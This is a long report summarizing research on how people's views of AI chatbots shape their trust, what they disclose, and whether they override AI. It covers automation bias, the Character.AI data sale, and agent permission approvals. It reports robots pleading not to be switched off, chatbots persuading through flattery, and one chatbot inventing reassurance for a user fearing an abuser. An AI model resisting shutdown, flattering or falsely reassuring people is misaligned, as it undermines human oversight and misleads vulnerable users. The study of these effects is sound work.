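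How the machine video changed people's thinking is less clear. In an earlier study with the same videos, 470 participants rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised these ratings in both studies, but it didn't make people more likely to accept Theta's answers. The machine video made people more alert to contradictions, but it had not measurably changed their ratings, and it had left them feeling more positive about the models than people who saw no video. Perhaps they learned something from it that the ratings don't cover, such as how a model can produce two incompatible sentences in one paragraph.

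The second study also found that participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models, such as reasoning and knowing things, agreed with Theta more often. Attributing emotions to the models did not predict agreement. Colombatto and colleagues found much the same in their population quiz.

No one watched two videos, so the experiment can't show what happens when a person changes frames. The results do hint that using a system can change how people see it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to rate the models' mental capacities either before or after answering the questions. In the tool and companion groups, those who had already used Theta gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities. In the companion group, their average rating was 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 among those who had not yet used it. But Theta contradicted itself half the time, far more often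 than a real chatbot would.

### People who follow wrong advice

Training in AI does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. Half received ChatGPT's own recommendations, and the other half received versions with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

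Expert reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given correct recommendations averaged 85%, and those given some with planted errors averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop in scores on those cases may have been about twice as large.

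The trial did not measure physicians' mental models of ChatGPT. One physician might have treated it as a textbook and another as a senior colleague, and both could have accepted the same wrong diagnosis. The scores also do not distinguish physicians who never questioned the recommendation from those who questioned it and found nothing wrong.

Radiologists can miss errors even when they are looking at the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the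 figures were 82% and 46%. They all had the image, so the problem was mainly that they didn't notice the errors, and expertise helped with that. These ratings don't show whether the experts also understood the AI better.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task but keeps thinking about the problem. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that with a calculator, "human reasoning stays in charge" (*Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially*, 2026). Both terms describe what people do rather than how they view the AI. Someone can regard a chatbot as a calculator and still surrender to it, since few people check a calculator's results.

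The three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known example asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others.

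In the first experiment, people who had the chatbot consulted it on about half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was correct and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 32% right when it was set to give the wrong one. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong.

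That extra confidence could make people less likely to look for errors, because people often check when they feel unsure. In a related finding, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit they don't know something when they get AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

Shaw and Nave then looked at all the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Their breakdown helps separate noticing an error from correcting it:

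| Condition | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and got the right answer | Rejected it but still got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three experiments | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| 30 seconds per question | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Payment for accuracy and immediate feedback | 58% | 37% | 5% |

People who rejected the wrong answer usually failed to find the right one under time pressure, but usually succeeded when they were given payment and feedback. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

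The 73% probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to come up with on their own, and people without a chatbot got more than half of their answers wrong, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Someone who worked through the problem carefully and made that mistake would also count as having surrendered, because the researchers inferred a lack of scrutiny from the answer. They measured trust in AI, enjoyment of thinking and reasoning ability, but not mental models. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, but this is a correlation and doesn't show what they thought they were trusting.

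Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether a longer conversation, in which people can ask questions and raise objections, helps them find errors. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser, usually a chatbot, always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

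When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Five conversations with a chatbot that was always wrong were not enough for people to notice that it was unreliable. However, the questions were difficult (students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right), so participants had little knowledge to help them recognize wrong answers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Someone who sees the chatbot as a friend may be particularly unlikely to treat flattery as a warning sign, but the researchers did not test this.

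In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers and gave participants feedback throughout. Participants relied on the chatbots more (83% against 65%), and a record of good advice helped the chatbots more than it helped the humans. Herold and colleagues found the opposite when they attributed identical records to an AI or a person. The two results may be compatible, because the human advisers in the newer experiment were real participants who may have argued less skilfully than the chatbots. Participants also rated their adviser in a final survey, but someone who thought of the chatbot as an encyclopedia and someone who thought of it as a clever friend could both give it the same high rating for trust.

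## How do views of a chatbot affect what people tell it?

People have a reason to confide in a chatbot whether they see it as a machine, which can't think less of them, or as a friend, someone they would normally confide in. Seeing it as a company's service that keeps records should make them more careful. Experiments support both reasons to confide, but their results differ on which is stronger. Researchers have tested the effect of seeing it as a company's service much less, and interviews suggest that people who see it this way often confide anyway.

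Deciding what to tell a chatbot is a form of oversight, because it limits what the system and its owner can do with the information. Mistakes about what to share are hard to undo. The woman with the tax question can't take back what she typed about her husband, though she can still look up the tax rule the next day.

Each frame also gives her some reason to do the opposite:

| Frame | Reason to tell it more | Reason to tell it less |
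|---|---|---|
| Machine | It can't form an opinion of me | It can't understand or comfort me |
| Friend | Friends share private things | A friend might be shocked, or tell someone |
| Company service | It gives better advice if it has the details | Someone could read, leak or sell the record |

### Two experiments with opposite results

The best-known evidence that people open up to machines is older than today's chatbots. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist for an interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked about things like how well they slept. The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer, and told the others that she was "like a puppet", controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. In both groups, a person actually controlled the interviewer in some sessions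 and software controlled her in the rest.

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a human or a computer was actually in control affected neither result. One participant said of the people supposedly listening in, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The difference in fear was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations when calculated from the reported averages and standard errors, although the paper gives 0.75.

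These measures covered how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. A second report on the same experiment, led by Lucas, also measured behaviour. Refinery29 reported that people who thought the interviewer was automated showed more sadness and were willing to answer more of the questions. USC Today, the university's news site, described them as more honest about their symptoms.

Guy Laban and colleagues found nearly the reverse in an experiment described by Dolan (2025) in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. Each of 22 adults had two text conversations, in random order. One partner introduced itself as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant, but both were the same chatbot following the same script. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. Most suspected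 that Sam was a chatbot too.

The two experiments differ in almost everything except the labels:

| | Animated interviewer | Sam and D12 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 145 after exclusions, each hearing one description | 22, each meeting both partners |
| What "human" meant | A stranger watching from another room | A named research assistant, chatting by text |
| Belief in the label | Researchers excluded people who didn't believe it | Most people doubted it |
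| Topics | Symptoms, with easier questions before and after | Health, work, social life and goals |
| More disclosure to the "machine" | More questions answered, more sadness shown | More emotional wording |
| More disclosure to the "human" | None reported | More words |

Laban's participants used stronger emotional language with D12, both positive and negative, even though they wrote less to it. The two studies may therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Someone can write 200 words about her job without mentioning anything she is ashamed of. A human name may make people write more about ordinary subjects, while an unseen listener makes them guard their secrets. To test this, researchers would have to ask both ordinary and sensitive questions under both labels and measure the same things each time.

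Each study also has a weakness that the other avoids. At least 64 of the 239 people in the older experiment didn't believe what the researchers had told them about who was in control. Excluding them makes sense in a study of belief, but the remaining groups may differ in more than the description they heard. Laban's team compared each person with herself, so a difference in talkativeness between groups can't explain the result. Theirs is one of the few experiments to change a person's frame for the same system and measure what she then does. But their sample of 22 people is very small, and the conversations were short.

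A larger study suggests that what the partner says also matters. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people take part in a text version of a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly. The replies, which the researchers had prepared in advance, came from either a person or a language model. In the more personal conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much it said about itself. These personal details were invented, but the human label kept people from discounting them.

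### Bonds with something that answers

Long before chatbots, people felt close to figures who didn't know them. In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television audiences feel they know a performer who talks as if to each of them alone. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman addressed every listener as her sweetheart. They called such relationships one-sided because the performer controls what happens, and listeners can accept it or switch off but can't change how the performer treats them.

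A chatbot tailors its replies to the user, picking up her nicknames and changing its tone when she asks. It also asks questions. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) collected 75 chats from people who regularly use AI for emotional support, and in 42 of them the AI asked something personal within its first three messages. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 shared ChatGPT conversations and found that some users revealed more and more sensitive information when ChatGPT asked for it.

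For disclosure, the most important difference from radio is that chatbot users type their side of the relationship into a company's product, partly because the product has asked them to. Anything a radio listener said to the Lonesome Gal stayed in his living room. A chatbot relationship is still one-sided in that the chatbot has no secrets of its own at risk.

The effects of such a relationship over time are less clear. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. On average, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way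 reported a bigger impact on their interactions with family and friends.

A "bigger" impact could be harmful or helpful. Participants rated the impact from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers measured the distance from 4, so answers of 2 and 6 got the same score. The link between seeing Replika as human and feeling an impact is a correlation between two self-reports, because the researchers assigned people to an activity, not to a view of Replika. The experiment provides little evidence about confiding in particular, and people paid to chat for ten minutes a day may hold back more than people who come looking for comfort.

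The evidence also doesn't establish that users become attached to chatbots. Psychologists usually use that word for a bond in which someone seeks out a particular figure when distressed, feels safer in its presence and suffers when separated from it. Eleven of the 24 people in Volpato's study described growing closeness or habitual use. One of them, Leigh (all the names are pseudonyms), said that after six months starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically" and called it "an emotional dump." That could be attachment or equally a habit, like keeping a diary. Volpato and colleagues warn that attachment can be mistaken for trust, and that familiarity can feel like trust even when users haven't weighed the risks. They cite reports of users mourning companions after a software upgrade, which look more like attachment, but such reports come from people who were upset enough to complain.

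### "Friend" and "information processor"

Volpato and colleagues had 24 participants keep diaries for two weeks and then interviewed them. Twenty-two described what the researchers call an "artificial human" mental model, which combines human-like and machine-like qualities. One participant, Syrl, said the AI had become "like my friend, maybe like, you know, best friend", but also that it did not understand what Syrl was trying to say.

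Syrl reconciled these views by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Trust in people involved mutual respect and empathy, and Syrl did not think that kind of trust was possible with an AI. Leigh spoke of suspending belief, which largely fits the make-believe accounts. As in Clark and Fischer's account of robots, "friend" and "information processor" describe different things here, so both can be true. Xiam is harder to classify, because Xiam felt that certain versions of the chatbot Claude actually cared about people, but called this a subjective impression.

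Knowing that the AI is a machine didn't always lead people to expect the right faults. Some participants thought it was objective because it isn't human. Yet half of the 24 worried that it flattered them or might make them dependent, which is hard to reconcile with objectivity. In one chat, Owen confided a fear of being found by an abusive relative. Owen had cut off the relative, who knew Owen's address. The AI replied that it had "seen many other people" in that situation and that none of their abusers had found them. Owen had some grounds for doubting this, since an information processor has no acquaintances to generalize from. Owen also remarked in the interview that an AI might say comforting things to keep its customers. The diaries and interviews don't show whether Owen doubted the reply at the time.

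The interviews for *A Conditional Companion* also contain both frames. Of the 20 participants, all living with conditions such as depression or anxiety, 11 valued disclosing things without judgement and 6 valued companionship. Four were in both groups, about as many as chance would produce. P1 told ChatGPT things they had held back from a therapist, because "I know it wouldn't judge me." P11 could raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot but would have found it very embarrassing to discuss with a counsellor.

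It is often impossible to tell from such remarks whether people see the chatbot as a machine that can't judge them or a friend who won't, because both feel equally safe to talk to. But P15 clearly saw a machine, dismissing embarrassment because "it's just AI," and P7 clearly saw a friend: "I consider it a friend because I know it'll never lie to me." The difference matters more for whether people check what the AI says than for what they confide in it, because P15's view leaves plenty of room for the AI to be wrong, while P7's gives less reason to look for errors.

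### What people think a chatbot remembers

Participants in those 20 interviews surprisingly rarely thought of the chatbot in terms of the company behind it. The interviewers had prepared questions about privacy, but participants did not discuss it in detail. Some had told a chatbot things they kept from therapists, who have a legal duty of confidentiality.

Part of the explanation may be that "memory" means several things in a chatbot, and users can observe only some of them:

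| Where the information is | What happens to it | Mistake a user could make |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The model receives the earlier messages again with each new one | Thinking a new chat erases the old one |
| A memory feature | The product saves details and adds them to later chats | Thinking that whatever the chatbot doesn't mention is gone |
| The company's records | Servers keep the transcript | Thinking nobody has what the chatbot can't recall |
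| Training data | The company may use chats to train later models, which can sometimes reproduce them | Thinking that deleting a chat removes it from a trained model |

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, who had varying ideas about how it produced replies and how the company used chats to improve it. Some of these ideas were wrong in ways that made it harder to reason about privacy. Most users did not know they could stop the company from using their chats for training, and the researchers thought the design of the opt-out setting discouraged people from using it. The products have changed a good deal since 2023, so the misunderstandings may have too.

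The 200 conversations came from people who had shared their chats through a browser extension and may not have expected the public to see them. The chats included personal details about other people as well as the users. The researchers deliberately oversampled conversations full of such details, so the sample shows what people disclose but not how often. In the running example, the record also includes details about the husband, who has never opened the app.

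Newer chatbots that refer back to earlier chats make memory more visible, but users can't judge that memory by asking the chatbot about it. Syrl wrote to one, "i dunno if you remember but i mentioned a self-fulfilling prophecy", and it answered, "of course I remember!" The part of the reply that Volpato and colleagues quote adds no details to what Syrl had just written, so the chatbot may or may not have had access to the earlier conversation. Participants in *A Conditional Companion* liked being remembered but wanted more say in it. "I like that it remembers, but I'd want to choose what it keeps," said P8. A setting that offered this choice would control what the chatbot brings up later, which may differ from what the company stores.

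None of the experiments above tested whether thinking about the company makes people disclose less, but the 2014 study offers a hint. The people who feared judgement in that study believed that somebody was listening at that moment. Gratch and colleagues contrast this with a survey method in which people write down their answers and seal them in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than aloud, even though they know that someone will eventually read the answers. A company's archive is more like the envelope than like a person listening live, so knowing about it may do little to hold people back.

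April, another of Volpato's participants, fits this pattern. In one interview, April said that the AI "can't form opinions about you", compared talking to it to role play, and expected the company to use the data in unwelcome ways. Seventeen of the 24 participants felt safer from judgement or gossip with an AI than with people, and six worried about what companies would do with their data. April was in both groups but still used AI for emotional support at least once a week. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, because one is about the chatbot and the other is about its owner, but the belief about the chatbot seems to have had more influence on what April typed.

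People who think about records tend to edit what they say rather than keep quiet. Almost all of Zhang's interviewees took some precaution, though many felt they had to give up privacy to get useful help. P17 from *A Conditional Companion* withheld personal details. P7, who trusted ChatGPT never to lie, removed identifying information from documents before sharing them, and said, "I'm not gonna give it my exact IP address". P7 may have meant a home address. An IP address, which identifies an internet connection, reaches a website automatically, so leaving it out of the chat doesn't hide it. Editing protects users against someone who sees only the text, but much less against the company, which can link the text to an account.

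### The sale of Character.AI

This risk was theoretical until a bankruptcy brought it to court in late 2026. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, sometimes for months, and stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October and sought to sell its assets, according to its notice to users, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

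Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI users' data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some of the chats were with "therapist" and "physician" characters, and dealt with self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. The characters couldn't form opinions of users, but the archive also held risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged, who might never have seen them.

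The states and the company disagreed about what users had been entitled to expect. The states quoted the privacy policy, which said "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company argued that the same policy already allowed it to transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A Justice Department official and most of the states asked for an independent ombudsman to advise on privacy. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the first agreement with a buyer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. The states complained that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

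*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement by Colorado's attorney general that families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder". That is plausible, but it comes from one side in a dispute, and nobody seems to have asked the users. Some may have thought of the characters as friends and never considered the company. Others may have known that the company kept their chats but not thought about what would happen if it ran out of money. A privacy policy wouldn't have helped them much, since the two sides disagree about what it permits.

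On 2 December the company announced that the same buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its chief executive said the new owner was committed to the company's safety standards. User data will move with the service, but the company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. State regulators were still objecting ahead of a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). An adult user who has only now begun to see Character.AI as a company that stores their messages can be more careful about what they write next, but the sale already includes what they wrote before.

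## When do people overrule, stop or switch off an AI?

People can override an AI by rejecting its answer, halting its action, shutting it down or replacing it. In each case, they must notice a reason to do so, have the authority, be willing, and be able to cope with the consequences. Their mental models of the AI mainly affect whether they notice a reason and are willing to act. Their authority and ability to cope with the consequences depend more on the product, the employer and the alternatives.

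For the woman with the chatbot, the four conditions might look like this:

| | Rejecting the tax answer | Stopping an email | Giving up the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a reason | The rule looks odd | The draft turns down an invitation she wanted | Its answers have been getting worse for months |
| Authority | Nobody can make her use the answer | It's her account, but she may have let the agent send without asking | She can leave, but only the company can withdraw the model |
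| Willingness | She trusts her doubt more than the chatbot | She will interrupt something that usually works | She doesn't mind ending what may feel like a friendship |
| Cost | Finding the rule herself | Reading the drafts | Losing its stored details about her, and a habit |

Someone who lets an AI's mistake through may have missed it, felt she had no right to object, or had no time to do the job herself. Any one of these is enough to prevent an override. Researchers often see only that she didn't override the AI, so they can't tell why.

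### Rejecting an answer

Two papers on computer advice, both older than ChatGPT, appear to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw only their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

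People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts). Seeing the results lowered their confidence in the model from about 3.1 to 2.6 out of 5, while seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly change their confidence in themselves. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

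Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, told them that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152. Participants who thought the same advice came from people moved 30% of the way. The experiment changed only what participants believed about the source, so it is good evidence that this belief affects how far people follow advice.

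The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the people guessing weights had not seen the algorithm fail. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier studies who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start out willing to follow an algorithm and become less willing once they see it err. In a later experiment by Logg and colleagues, the preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

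More recent reviews find a small average preference for humans. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 comparisons between AI and human alternatives, covering about 119,000 people, and found an average difference of 0.15 standard deviations in favour of the humans. At that difference, a randomly chosen response to an AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 46% of the time. The gap shrank over the years. Only 37 of the 287 comparisons involved general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so the average mostly reflects reactions to specialized systems.

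The average also hides large differences between tasks. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI (by 0.27 standard deviations) when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans (by 0.50). The woman might therefore accept the chatbot's arithmetic and reject its view of her marriage without changing her mind about what the chatbot is. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis which found that people prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but rate human and AI advice equally when they only have to judge it. A survey about the quality of a chatbot's advice could therefore miss people's reluctance to act on it.

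People who are reluctant to take an AI's advice sometimes accept it anyway. In an experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often.

### Perfect machines and fallible helpers

People can judge a machine's mistake more harshly than the same mistake made by a human. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so read any error as a sign that it is fundamentally inadequate. They more readily blame a human's error on the circumstances. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions another possible reason, that people doubt an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

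Some arithmetic shows how much the expectation can matter. Two users each think there is a 10% chance that a chatbot is no good at tax, in which case it would be wrong half the time. The first thinks a good chatbot would be wrong 1% of the time, as a near-perfect machine might be. The second thinks a good one would be wrong 20% of the time, like a hurried but helpful colleague. If *e* is that expected error rate, then after one mistake the probability that the chatbot is no good is

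(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9*e*)

This comes to 85% for the first user and 22% for the second. The first has good reason to stop using the chatbot for tax. The second would need to see three mistakes in a row before thinking it more likely to be bad than good. Both reason correctly from what they believe, and who ends up better off depends on how often good chatbots are actually wrong. Being mistaken about that would lead the first user to give up a useful tool and the second to keep a bad one for too long.

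Expecting perfection could also make her less likely to find the mistake, since she would see little reason to check a machine she believes is never wrong. People who expect machines to be perfect may therefore override them too rarely before the first visible error and too often after it. The participants who abandoned the statistical model didn't have to find its errors, because the researchers displayed the true results beside its forecasts. Chatbot users seldom get such a display. That may be why, until someone told them the right answers, the people in Jones and colleagues' experiment kept believing a chatbot that was always wrong.

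Unrealistic expectations don't explain everything, though. In one of the 2015 studies, participants ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 61% of states exactly right, but its actual rate was 12%. They also expected too much of humans, predicting 33% when the actual rate was 4%. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, those who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't (55% against 63%). Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's small mistakes than from a human's large ones.

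People who see an AI as a friend might react less strongly to its errors, as they would with a human friend. This could be risky for people who badly want the friendship. Shu, Jia and He (2026) warn in *Who Listens to AI?* that people with high attachment anxiety may adopt AI advice too readily, even when it is wrong.

People can also correct an answer without rejecting the whole system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can edit anything they receive. Many of the graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed responded to failures by dropping the chatbot for some tasks and keeping it for others.

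### Halting an action

People are warier of an AI that acts than of one that advises. In Li and colleagues' meta-analysis, acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for systems that carried out actions with little human intervention. Acceptance was also lower for human-like systems, although that estimate rests on only 18 comparisons. The researchers classified the systems by their features and did not ask participants which ones they regarded as agents, so both findings are only indirect evidence that people hold agents to a higher standard than tools.

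People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt the agent during a turn, which is a stretch of work between its starting and stopping.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
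|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user auto-approved everything | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. If this is right, users can oversee an AI just as well or better while approving fewer steps individually.

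The figures could also have less reassuring explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Someone who used it that often may have been keen to hand over work from the first week.

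Users may interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than catching an error. When Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Someone who interrupts more often may be supervising more closely or just be less patient.

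Six months later, Anthropic published evidence that points towards complacency. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. More tellingly, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. They were evidently willing to refuse it when asked for their opinion on a plan, but the fortieth request to run a routine command mostly just interrupts their work.

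To measure attention directly, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better.

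The decline within a session fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, but it happened over hours, while approvals changed over months. A programmer could pay less attention to requests over an afternoon and still become a better supervisor over a year. To tell learned monitoring from complacency, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous action in the work of new and experienced users, including those who approve everything automatically, and count how many stop it in time. Neither set of figures includes what users thought the agent was, so neither is direct evidence about mental models.

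People who watch an AI instead of approving each action check its work during or after the action rather than before it. That is usually good enough for code, which a programmer can test and restore, but not for an email. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its wider business customers appeared irreversible, and it gave sending an email to a customer as its example. When the woman lets the chatbot answer her messages without asking, she can interrupt it after the third bad reply, but all three have already been sent.

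Professionals who expect to supervise agents worry about being held responsible for actions they did not take. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI that could, for example, arrange referrals or discharges by itself. One physician, who feared slowly losing control over the work, said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible." A nurse raised the question of authority, wanting to know "what I can do if I disagree". A hospital could hold her responsible for an agent's mistakes without giving her any practical way to stop the agent.

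The interviewees also expected checking to become a job in itself. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," the same nurse said. If checking a discharge plan takes as long as writing one, staff on a busy ward have a strong reason to skip the check, whatever they believe about AI. Another nurse warned of complacency in much the same terms as researchers: "The danger is that people stop questioning the system because it usually works."

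These are expectations about the future, and the interviewers had described agentic AI to everyone beforehand. The participants still drew their own distinction between a tool they consult and a system that manages part of the work. They were more comfortable delegating scheduling and paperwork than clinical decisions involving risk. That distinction would help them decide where to watch most closely, if they keep to it after the system has worked well for a year.

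### Switching a system off

Most people switch off a machine without hesitating, unless it behaves as though it minds. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people switch off a talking, cat-like robot that begged them not to. Participants hesitated for 34.5 seconds on average when the robot was made to seem intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it was made to seem unintelligent and disagreeable. All of them eventually switched it off, with a scientist watching and telling them to do it, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*.

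In a later experiment, people could choose whether to switch a robot off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, had 85 people interact with Nao, a small humanoid robot that behaved either socially or like a machine. When it was time to switch Nao off, it either said nothing or objected, saying it was afraid of the dark and pleading, "No! Please do not switch me off!" Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard nothing, according to Slashdot's *New study finds it's harder to turn off a robot*.

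The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that the 13 people who left the robot on most often said they felt sorry for it. The next most common reason was that they didn't want to act against its will, and a couple of people didn't want to spoil the experiment. Some may have treated the robot as a being with wishes, while others may have wondered what the researchers wanted.

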